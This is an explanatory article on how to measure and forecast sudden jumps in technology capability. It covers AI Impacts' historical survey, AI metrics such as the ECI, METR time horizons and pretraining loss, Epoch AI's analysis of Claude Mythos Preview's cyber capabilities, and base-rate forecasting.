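# How the public and governments respond to sudden jumps in technology capability

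## What counts as a jump in a capability trend

A jump in technology capability is an advance that puts some measure of a technology's performance well above its earlier trend. Most technologies rarely jump. Chess programs, particle accelerators and undersea cables improved by fairly small steps for decades, and anyone could have made a decent guess at the next record by extending the trend in past ones. Occasionally such a guess is far too low, as it would have been in 1858, when the first transatlantic telegraph cable cut the time to send a short message between Europe and America from the length of a sea voyage to a matter of hours.

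Some sudden jumps in capability draw the attention of people who had previously ignored the technology, including heads of government. The Soviet satellite Sputnik did this in 1957, and AI models did in 2025 and 2026. It is unclear how much the alarm depends on the size of the jump and how much on other factors, such as how visible the event was or how few people expected it. Answering that requires a way to measure the size of the jump.

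A *capability metric* is a number that measures what a technology can do, such as a speed record, the height of the tallest building, or a test score. Its *trend* is the path of its record values over time, and *extrapolation* means extending that path past the last data point. A *discontinuity*, or jump, is an advance that lands well above the extrapolated path. Its size is the number of months or years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. A *trend break* is a lasting change in the rate of progress. A *surprise* is the gap between what happened and what a given group of people expected. It can be large even when the metric stays on its trend, because many people don't know the trend.

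Common metrics of AI capability include the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) and the *time horizon*. The ECI, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The time horizon comes from the evaluation group METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that an AI model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. It measures task difficulty, not how long the AI works, which is typically several times less than the expert's time.

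The third metric is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a base language model predicts text it has not seen. A base model has completed only the first stage of training, on huge amounts of text. Lower loss is better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to write code and solve science problems, among other things. All three metrics are uncertain, and a *confidence interval* expresses this uncertainty as a range of values compatible with the data at a stated level. For example, Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a score of 147.1, with a 90% interval from 145.3 to 148.5.

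### Sizing a jump in years

The research group AI Impacts worked out a way to size jumps while looking for historical evidence on whether AI progress would be smooth. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group kept extending until 2020, gives the size of each jump as the number of years by which the advance came early:

years ahead of trend = (new value − extrapolated value) ÷ past yearly rate

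Suppose a metric has risen by 10 points a year and the last record was 100. One year later, someone sets a record of 150. At the earlier rate, the record would have been 110, so the new one is 40 points, or four years of progress, ahead of the trend. AI Impacts gets the same answer by counting the 50-point gain as five years of progress and subtracting the one year that passed.

Many technologies grow by a constant factor each year instead of a constant amount, so their progress is measured in doublings. If a metric doubles every year, an eightfold gain is three doublings, or three years of progress. If that gain took one year, the advance is two years ahead of the trend. For any exponential trend, the size of a jump in years is log(new ÷ old) ÷ log(yearly growth factor), minus the years elapsed.

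This simple arithmetic involves a fair amount of judgment, as AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* acknowledges. The researchers assume a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly follow some other curve. They take the past rate as the average between two data points, not as a line of best fit, and they choose which stretch of history to average over. When progress seems to have sped up, they generally wait for the third point before starting a new trend. Because they subtract elapsed time, a metric that doesn't change for a century and then makes all of that century's expected progress at once does not count as a jump.

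AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also excludes increases from zero, because they aren't very interesting. For example, on the first day a brand of scooter was produced, the number in the world went from zero to one, which the formula counts as infinitely many years of progress.

Finally, a new point can lie far from the best-guess trend line because the earlier data were too sparse or irregular to establish a trend. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend, and AI Impacts calls those that did *robust*.

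### What the historical survey found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas, from building heights to superconductors. Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century of progress in at least one metric. Another 53 events produced jumps of at least ten years that were smaller or less robust. Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one jump of ten years or more.

The telegraph cable of 1858 is among the largest jumps, 2,085 years ahead of the trend in transatlantic message speed. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, averaged 106 knots and was 351 years ahead of the speed trend for both passengers and military payloads. In 1987 a ceramic compound known as YBCO raised the highest temperature at which any material superconducts (carries current without resistance), and was 140 years ahead of the trend. This jump also came with a trend break. The record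 had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and afterwards it rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

Some celebrated inventions are missing from the list. AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years' progress in reducing American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived, and none in image recognition from AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that many people credit with starting the modern AI boom.

Jumps are less common than the counts suggest. The researchers started from about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, and chose metrics partly because they looked likely to contain a jump. They treat their frequencies as a loose upper bound, so forecasts that use them as base rates will tend to overstate the chance of a jump.

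Ten years is also a coarse threshold for a field that moves as fast as AI. The best-documented recent case is the arrival in September 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On the day the first of them came out, Epoch AI's fitted line for ordinary models stood at about 132.6 on the ECI, and the line for reasoning models began at 137.3. The older models had been gaining about 6 points a year, so the gap of 4.7 points equals roughly nine months of progress, far below the historical survey's ten-year threshold. The jump mattered more because progress also sped up, with the frontier gaining 14 points a year since then. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports both a one-off jump and a faster trend.

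### The metric and the line

The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. AI Impacts found no clear progress in energy per unit of cost, though it calls that evidence weak. Both measures are reasonable, since a general who has to fit a bomb into an aircraft cares about its weight, and a mining company would care what its explosives cost.

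The choice of curve can matter just as much. The *Great Eastern*, a gigantic British steamship of 1858, is around 400 years ahead of the trend if one expects ship sizes to grow exponentially. But warships of the period had been growing faster than exponentially, along a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards a vertical line. The same ship is 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. The effect is smaller for land speed records, which show no jump above ten years against one long straight line but four if one splits the history into several lines.

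A similar problem arises in AI, where pretraining loss showed little progress from 2023 to 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over the same period, the highest ECI score rose from 126 to about 155. Most of the improvement came from the later stage of training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

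Loss began to fall faster later. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written with Tom Cunningham for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss of OpenAI's published models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The trend in loss therefore broke in early 2026, while the trend in the other metric broke in September 2024. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues for loss as a common measure for all AI developers. That seems reasonable for tracking the first stage of training, but loss would have given poor warning of reasoning models.

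Even among tests of finished models, whether progress has sped up depends on the test. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four metrics and found it in three: the ECI, the time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. A single straight line best fitted results on the fourth, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems where models get five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their training at this kind of setting. It also notes that the three accelerating metrics rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may be less general than it looks.

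When a jump appears can depend on whose models the trend includes. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of notes begun in 2024, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist split the ECI by company and found that the 2024 break came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept improving at their earlier rate until late 2025, then sped up by a similar factor of about two. On this reading, the two companies each accelerated once, at different times, and the industry as a whole did not accelerate twice. The data for a single company are sparse, so this is more a warning about relying on averages than a settled account.

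Trends also go out of date. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, compares the older estimate, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. A model that quadrupled the record seven months after it was set would be seven months ahead of the older trend but on schedule for the newer one.

### Smooth progress that looks sudden

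A metric can also jump because of how it combines the steps of a task. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, each step has the same chance of success, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The chance of completing it is then the per-step success rate raised to the 50th power.

| Success rate per step | Success rate on the 50-step task |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 92% | 1.5% |
| 94% | 4.5% |
| 96% | 13% |
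| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 60% |

Going from 90% to 92% per step adds one percentage point to the success rate on the whole task, and hardly anyone would notice. Going from 96% to 98% adds 23. An engineer who logs individual errors records steady improvement throughout, while a customer who only wants the finished job gets a useless tool for years and then, rather abruptly, a useful one. (One could object that going from 90% to 99% is no small change, since it cuts errors tenfold. That is true, and it shows again how much depends on the scale.)

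This arithmetic describes one mechanism but is not a model of AI agents, because a capable agent can notice and repair a mistake, and errors are not spread evenly. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every step carried the same risk, tasks of similar length would mostly have similar, middling success rates.

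Still, people who work with AI describe something like a jump. In The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, an edited interview, the OpenAI researcher says progress felt sudden partly because the tools became reliable enough to be useful in practice. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, wrote that with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, at the end of 2025, small improvements had crossed "an invisible capability line" and made it possible to tackle many harder coding problems. Yet both models scored below the trend line on the ECI. GPT-5.2 scored 153.3 and Opus 4.5 scored 150.0, while the trend at their releases was between 154 and 155. A general index could miss a jump confined to coding, so these scores don't disprove Willison's claim. But users seem to have felt a jump that did not appear in the broad trend.

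The same issue lay behind a dispute in 2022 and 2023 over "emergent abilities". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small language models scored no better than chance and models beyond a certain size did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that much of the sharpness came from the scoring. In arithmetic, for example, the usual score gave credit only when every digit was right, like a smaller version of the 50-step task. With partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden rise became gradual.

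*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. On some tasks, models stayed at chance until loss fell below a particular level, and this threshold remained under smoother scoring. So all-or-nothing scoring explains part of the suddenness, but probably not all of it. The practical difficulty that Wei and colleagues raised also remains. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying of OpenAI's loss figures that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

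### Jump, surprise, event, consequence

In ordinary talk "a jump" can mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

A jump is measured by comparing a metric with its extrapolated past trend, so one can happen when almost nobody notices. AI Impacts puts argon flashes, which are extremely bright and brief bursts of artificial light, roughly 1,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in light intensity, yet nobody remembers them causing public alarm.

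Whether a new model is a surprise depends on what the observer expected. Someone who tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and next looked at AI in December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro came out, would have seen a gain of 25 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). But GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 155.1 was almost exactly on the trend line that Epoch AI later fitted, which gives 155.0 for that day.

The event that the public notices may not coincide with the jump in capability. The R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile, was about 500 years ahead of the trend in how fast a military payload could cross the Atlantic. It first flew successfully in August 1957, but the event that the world noticed came in October, when a rocket of the same family put Sputnik into orbit.

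A practical consequence is a change in what people can do or in what happens to them. It can occur without a jump, as when syphilis declined steeply in the United States, or fail to follow one, as when the *Great Eastern* lost money as a passenger ship. METR similarly cautions that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean AI can do a full day of someone's job, because METR's tasks are tidy and self-contained, while most jobs depend on context, other people and results that a program cannot score.

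## Measuring a jump from few and noisy data points

Each leading AI company releases a few major models a year, and every model's score has some error. There are therefore perhaps one or two dozen data points for judging whether AI has jumped, and no later points to confirm the newest one, which is the one in dispute. In 2026, analysts tried to measure a jump in AI's cybersecurity skills, test whether AI progress as a whole had sped up, and explain a sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss.

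### From fifteen benchmarks to one number

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic limited access to selected organisations that would use it to secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic described a leap in the model's ability to find weaknesses in software and to build exploits, which are working ways to take advantage of a weakness. The announcement alarmed several governments. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on many tests and had been released without causing a catastrophe.

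For Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the group collected about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit building. Few models had taken all of them, so a simple average would have compared models on different tests. Epoch AI instead adapted the method behind its general capabilities index, which comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model has one unknown ability. Each test has a difficulty and a slope, which measures how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI gives the formula for a similar index in mathematics:

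chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores at once. This lets researchers compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they took.

The formula also explains why old benchmarks stop being useful. With a slope of 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds 50% of the time. Two more units of ability raise that to 88%, the next two to 98%, and the next two to 99.8%. Near the top, a large gain in ability adds almost nothing to the score, and the benchmark is *saturated*.

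On the combined index, scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5. So both models were probably ahead of the trend, but the size of the Mythos jump is uncertain by a factor of about four. The overlap between the intervals is only weak evidence that the models were equally good, because both intervals include the uncertainty of the same trend line.

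The single number also depends on some rough inputs. Epoch AI read several scores off published charts. Some developers count a success only on the first attempt, while others count a success in any of eight or more attempts. Epoch AI also estimated the highest achievable score on some tests. One benchmark contains 898 real weaknesses, but its creators thought that only 60–70% of them permit the kind of attack the test asks for, so Epoch AI treated 65% as full marks. Any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results. The UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview completed one simulated attack in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. Epoch AI could not include this result because the institute had not published the model's average progress through the simulation.

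The sceptics' view was reasonable, because Mythos Preview had two versions. The first, an early checkpoint saved partway through development, was very close to GPT-5.5 in capability. The second, which the Glasswing partners received in April, was much stronger. Some published comparisons used the early version. Others used the April version on nearly saturated benchmarks, where even a large advantage would hardly show. The gap became clear only when the institute tested the April version and harder benchmarks came out.

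### More flaws found, or more searching

Anthropic also claimed that the model was much better at finding flaws. This claim was harder to check because Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for it, so Epoch AI used counts of real flaws instead. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

May's count of flaws was 3.6 times the baseline. That looks like a jump in capability, but the count depends on both how good each search is and how many searches people run. Running 3.6 times as many searches, each as productive as before, would have produced the same count. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to Glasswing, so an increase that large is quite possible.

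A fairer test is to run the new model on code that older tools have already searched. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Glasswing. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. The start-up AISLE also said that small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This is weaker evidence, because recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI concluded that the jump in exploit building was real, but that the gain in finding flaws on a fixed budget was unclear. It thought that, in finding flaws, the model was better mostly at avoiding false alarms and judging which flaws were serious.

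A few months later, Cunningham and Rush (2026), researchers at METR, looked for the same kind of change across several fields in *How much has discovery accelerated?* They had AI agents collect public records of discoveries, then looked for a change of slope around January 2026. Reported software flaws had risen sharply. The number reported in curl went from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026, and the number in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, went from 6 to 39 by early August. People or companies using AI reported at least 15 of the curl flaws. Mythos Preview had added little to the curl total in Epoch AI's account, so the quadrupling came from many people using many tools. This fits a surge in searching, or a general improvement in the tools, better than a leap by one model.

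The number of recorded flaws rose 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers are known to exploit rose only 10%. Attackers may start exploiting a flaw months or years after it is disclosed, so the two rates may still converge.

The evidence was weaker in the other fields. Mathematicians were posting many more papers, and the monthly number in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, but more papers need not mean more discoveries. The famous lists of open problems were too short to give a reliable rate of solutions. Solutions to the longer list of problems posed by Paul Erdős did rise, but Cunningham and Rush could not explain the part of the rise that came in 2024. They found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithm improvement. The chess program Stockfish, for example, has gained around 50 rating points a year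 since 2013, with no sign of speeding up.

One suggested explanation is that people spent more on finding flaws than on other kinds of discovery. AI may also suit some problems better than others, and AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret. These explanations are hard to tell apart using public counts alone.

### A single leap can look like a faster rate

Even when a jump is real, it is easy to mistake for a lasting acceleration. Suppose a metric rises by 10 points a year, gains an extra 10 points in one leap, and then goes on rising by 10 a year. Someone who measures the rate of progress from just before the leap will get

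measured rate = true rate + size of leap ÷ years since the leap

| Time since the leap | Measured rate, in points a year |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 50 |
| 6 months | 30 |
| 1 year | 20 |
| 2 years | 15 |
| 5 years | 12 |

The illusion is strongest in the first few months, which is also when people are most eager for an answer.

Todd wrote *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* soon after Mythos Preview appeared. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the model represented about six months of progress in two months. But when outsiders converted its score to Epoch AI's scale, it came out at about 161, roughly on trend. A reader pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic scores, but the first compared Mythos Preview with earlier Anthropic models and the second compared it with the whole industry. Anthropic had been behind on the industry scale, so a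 large gain over its earlier models could simply have brought it level with the industry.

Todd considered four explanations. The result could be a fluke or a catch-up. Anthropic could have used an unusually large amount of computing power, which it could not keep increasing at that pace. (The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times as large.) AI could have learned general skills that carry over to much longer tasks. Or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much faster. Only the last two would be reasons to expect the faster pace to continue.

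The fourth explanation would have to account for six months of progress in two, which is three times the normal pace. Anthropic's researchers estimated in an informal survey that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive, but Todd thought a figure of about 1.6 more realistic. Because research also needs computing power, a 1.6-fold gain in productivity would speed up overall progress by a factor of only about 1.2. Todd favoured the first two explanations without ruling out the others, which seems reasonable given a single data point.

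### Letting rival curves make predictions

With a longer record, researchers can separate a jump from a change in the rate of progress. Epoch AI's April 2026 report, which found acceleration in three of four metrics, compared eight candidate fits on each metric, including a straight line, a line with one bend, an exponential and a hyperbola. Another candidate was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, which allows for both a jump and a change of rate.

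Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to, a method called *cross-validation*. Picking the curve that best fitted past data would have been a mistake, because a line with a bend can always fit at least as well as a straight line, since the bend can be zero. For the ECI, the researchers fitted every curve to models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict later ones. They then added the next model, refitted the curves, predicted again, and repeated this through the rest of the data. The best curve was the one with the smallest typical error over the following six months. They had fixed the six-month period in advance, so they could not pick whichever period gave the most interesting answer.

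The researchers also checked whether the result depended on how they prepared the data. For example, if companies start releasing models more often, a chart with one point per release can make progress look faster than it was. Filling in daily values between releases avoids this. The researchers then dropped individual observations or blocks of them to see whether a different curve would fit best.

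The two-line curve did best overall on the three metrics that showed acceleration, but on any one metric several other accelerating curves did nearly as well. The two-line curve implies one leap followed by steady, faster progress, while an exponential or a hyperbola implies that progress will keep getting faster. The data were good enough to reject a constant rate since 2023 but not to show which of these accelerating curves was right.

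The fourth metric, WeirdML, is weak evidence against a general acceleration because it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Cross-validation also cannot remove hindsight. By 2026 everyone in the field knew that reasoning models had arrived in late 2024, and one of the eight candidates had that division built in, which is sensible but which nobody would have thought to do in 2023.

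Errors in a metric sometimes distort trends less than individual scores. METR's time horizons depend on estimates of how long people take to do each task, and these estimates rest on few attempts and sometimes on guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026) re-examined them in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*. A plausible systematic error in the estimates could make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how long the horizons take to double. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

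### When the frontier changes hands

The ECI trend that Epoch AI tested follows the best model available from any company, and such a trend can accelerate even when no company does. Suppose company A scores 100 and gains 5 points a year, while company B scores 90 and gains 10. B catches up with A after two years, and the top score then rises by 10 points a year instead of 5, even though both companies are improving at the same pace as before.

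The pattern in AI seems to have been slightly different, if the separate breaks that nostalgebraist found at OpenAI and Anthropic are real. OpenAI sped up first and took the lead. Anthropic then sped up from a slightly higher starting rate, caught up, and took the lead itself. nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both breaks.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. But nobody gave that explanation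 for OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024, when AI agents were still too weak to help much, and nostalgebraist sees no obvious reason why Anthropic's speed-up should need it.

The similarity is suggestive, but breaks of the same size can have different causes. Outsiders can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it, and METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore check the acceleration more easily than its cause.

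Even the visible data allow more than one reading. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's models without a trend line, with only public models, and with only the largest models of each period. METR had argued against a jump with no change in the rate of progress. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos fits quite well if progress is also 1.63 times as fast afterwards. On that reading, part of the apparent doubling comes from the jump.

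### The sudden fall in OpenAI's loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. It measured them all on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. In the two-line fit by Cotra and Denain, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

These are changes in the logarithm of *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations the model chooses from at each point in a text. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual, perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and then by about 14% a year. This is surprising because one would expect the curve to flatten. Under standard scaling laws, each doubling of the computing power used in training reduces loss by less than the previous doubling did.

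The figure of 7.1 depends a good deal on the choice of lines. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as about four to ten times, depending on the fit. The ratio is high partly because progress before 2026 was slow. Averaged over the whole period since 2022, the two lines fall by about 0.045 a year, and the 2026 rate is three to four times that.

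METR had to place the break after seeing the data, since OpenAI released all the points at once. This makes it easier to find a break by chance. If an analyst has 13 points and wants at least three on each side, there are eight places to put a break. If each had an independent 5% chance of looking significant through luck, there would be a 34% chance that at least one did. The tests overlap, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 5%. A change as large as OpenAI's is unlikely to be pure luck, but smaller breaks that people spot by looking at a chart deserve more suspicion.

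There are also doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change that came with GPT-4o in its tokenizer, the program that splits text into pieces for the model to predict. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the later fall look steeper. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the whole curve's shape could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits the sample of code was small. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, also scored about the same as the much later GPT-5.5, so a chart of record values alone would have an earlier drop followed by a long flat stretch.

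gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a simple explanation for the break, and criticises METR for leaving it out. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to the break, its president Greg Brockman described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI also had computing power that its earlier models had not used. Once it fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply the delayed research and the spare computing power together, over a few larger and larger training runs. gw puts five or six months between that model and GPT-6.2, and outside estimates of three or four months for the largest training runs would fit into that gap. gw does not claim that this is definitely what happened, only that it is the explanation to beat.

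If gw is right, the steep line is mostly a delayed jump spread over several models, and loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Anthropic's figures, published on 4 December, give this some support. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. Part of the difference, in METR's view, may be that Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That would fit OpenAI having more catching up to do. But a backlog at OpenAI would not explain a speedup at Anthropic, if there was one. The companies also used different data, so their curves are not directly comparable.

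The other puzzle is that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a matching break in early 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the method behind METR's index. In a research note of 5 December, which METR describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, three of its researchers proposed that a model's score depends on the strength of the base model, which loss measures, and on how well the model uses extra output, such as the long reasoning it writes before an answer. Both indices let models use as much output as they need, so a company can raise its scores by improving either the base model or the use of extra output.

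On this account, OpenAI's gains in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from better use of output, while loss barely changed. In 2026 more of the gains came from the base model, and overall progress continued at about the same rate. This is plausible, but it requires one source of progress to have slowed at about the time the other sped up. That could be a coincidence, or OpenAI could have moved researchers and computing power from one to the other.

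## Putting odds on a jump before it happens

A trend line gives the value to expect next year if nothing unusual happens. To allow for a jump, a forecaster also needs the probability that one will happen. The usual starting point is a *base rate*, which is how often jumps have occurred in comparable cases. If similar technologies have jumped about once in fifty years, the base rate is about 2% a year.

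To turn a yearly chance into a chance over several years, work out how likely it is that no jump happens and subtract that from 1:

chance of at least one jump = 1 − (1 − yearly chance)^years

If the chance of a jump is 2% each year, the chance of five years without one is 0.98^5, or 90.4%, so the chance of at least one is 9.6%. Over twenty years it is 33%. Adding the yearly chances together gives nearly the same answer when they are small (10% instead of 9.6% over five years), but the sum is far too high when they are large. With a 20% yearly chance, adding gives 100% over five years, while the correct figure is 67%.

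The formula assumes that the yearly chance stays the same and that each year is independent of the others, which may not be true for AI. The bigger difficulty is finding a credible estimate of that yearly chance.

### Rates from older technologies

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a survey by AI Impacts, gives several rates for large robust jumps, those worth more than a century of progress. The average trend had about 0.001 of them a year, or a 0.1% yearly chance. Counted by records instead of years, 1.4% of new data points were large jumps. In a field that sets ten records a year, that implies a 13% chance of a large jump each year, more than a hundred times the 0.1% figure.

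The yearly rate is so low partly because some of the trends are ancient. The record height for a structure took seven thousand years to rise from five metres to thirteen, and all those years count towards the rate. While the yearly rate may be too low for AI, the rate per record is probably too high, because AI records come so close together that each one tends to be a small step.

Both rates are also upper bounds at best, as is the 32% share of trends that had a large jump, because AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain one. Jumps far smaller than a century of progress can also alarm governments. Claude Mythos Preview alarmed several, and it was only about seven months ahead of its trend. So the AI Impacts cases can't supply a usable yearly rate for AI.

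They are more useful as clues about when to expect a jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it can cross the Atlantic only if it starts at about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, but rockets that could not cross the ocean did not appear in the record for crossing it. Grace points out that someone who plotted rocket speeds separately could have predicted the jump.

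Grace also noticed that the growth rate changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those 15 at least one such change coincided with a jump. This observation was quick and needs checking, but if it holds, a forecast that includes a jump should also include faster progress afterwards.

### The argument over a prior

A *prior* is the probability a forecaster holds before looking at evidence about the particular case. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to find one without the selection problem by starting from fifty technologies in a Wikipedia list, whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. Sempere read briefly about each and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps were big, or 24% of the list. If a closer look confirmed a third of those, four would remain, or 8%, which Sempere rounds to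 10%.

The yearly rate again depends on the starting date. The average wait for a big jump was 1,055 years from the first mention of each technology, or about 0.1% a year. But that includes time when people dreamed of flying and had no engines. The average wait falls to 88 years, or about 1% a year, if we exclude printing and count from 1750 or the start of the technology, whichever is later.

For AI, Sempere raised the figures to a 30% chance of a large robust jump at some point and, if AI is the kind of technology that jumps, a 2% chance each year. The yearly figure compounds to 9.6% over five years, but this applies only if AI does jump at some point. Multiplying it by the 30% chance of that gives an overall five-year chance of 2.9%. Sempere admits that these adjustments come from forecasting experience rather than a principled method.

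In the comments, an AI Impacts researcher objected to reducing the twelve jumps to four. The 32% used for this was the share of trends that passed the last stages of a long screening, and Sempere's cases had been screened less. AI Impacts had examined seven of Sempere's big jumps and confirmed three. Using that share changes the estimate only slightly, from four technologies out of fifty to five.

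Another commenter thought the exercise was close to useless, because with enough digging in archives almost anything follows a smooth line on some graph, as coronavirus cases did. The commenter preferred to ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and the people who make their decisions, which is a good question but one about surprise.

Sempere thought GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, might have been a jump. A reader replied that OpenAI had simply spent more money to move further along a curve it already knew. A jump would therefore require a sudden rise in spending, and outsiders can judge how likely that is. Even a secret trillion-dollar project, ten thousand times the size of the largest ones at the time, would have put computing power slightly less than four years ahead of its trend. Another reader answered that there is no single measure that matters, since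 a model could be on trend at predicting text and far ahead at writing code. Counting several measures raises the odds of a jump. If 20 independent metrics each have a 1% chance of jumping, there is an 18% chance that at least one does.

AI Impacts considered whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across the board, deserves higher odds of a sudden jump than other technologies. One argument is that humans achieve vastly more than the other apes despite being closely related to them, so a small step in AI might also bring an enormous gain. AI Impacts replied that evolution was not selecting for the things humans are unusually good at, and that a chimp-sized brain built for those things might have done nearly as well. Another argument is that AI will speed up AI research, so each advance will make the next one come sooner. AI Impacts replied that feedback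 loops are common and very rarely run far enough to dominate. It found none of the arguments convincing but left the question open. METR later found that AI probably accounted for most of Anthropic's acceleration, which makes the feedback argument harder to dismiss.

### A forecast with two scenarios

A forecast has to show the odds the forecaster has chosen. A *mixture forecast* describes two or more scenarios and gives each a weight. For example, suppose a metric stands at 100 and gains 15 points a year, and a forecaster puts a 90% probability on the trend continuing next year and 10% on a jump. If the trend continues, next year's value follows a bell curve around 115 with a standard deviation of 4. If a jump adds another two years' progress, the value follows a wider curve around 145 with a standard deviation of 10.

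| | Trend only | 90% trend, 10% jump |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 115 | 116 |
| Mean | 115 | 118 |
| 90th percentile | 120 | 126 |
| 95th percentile | 122 | 145 |
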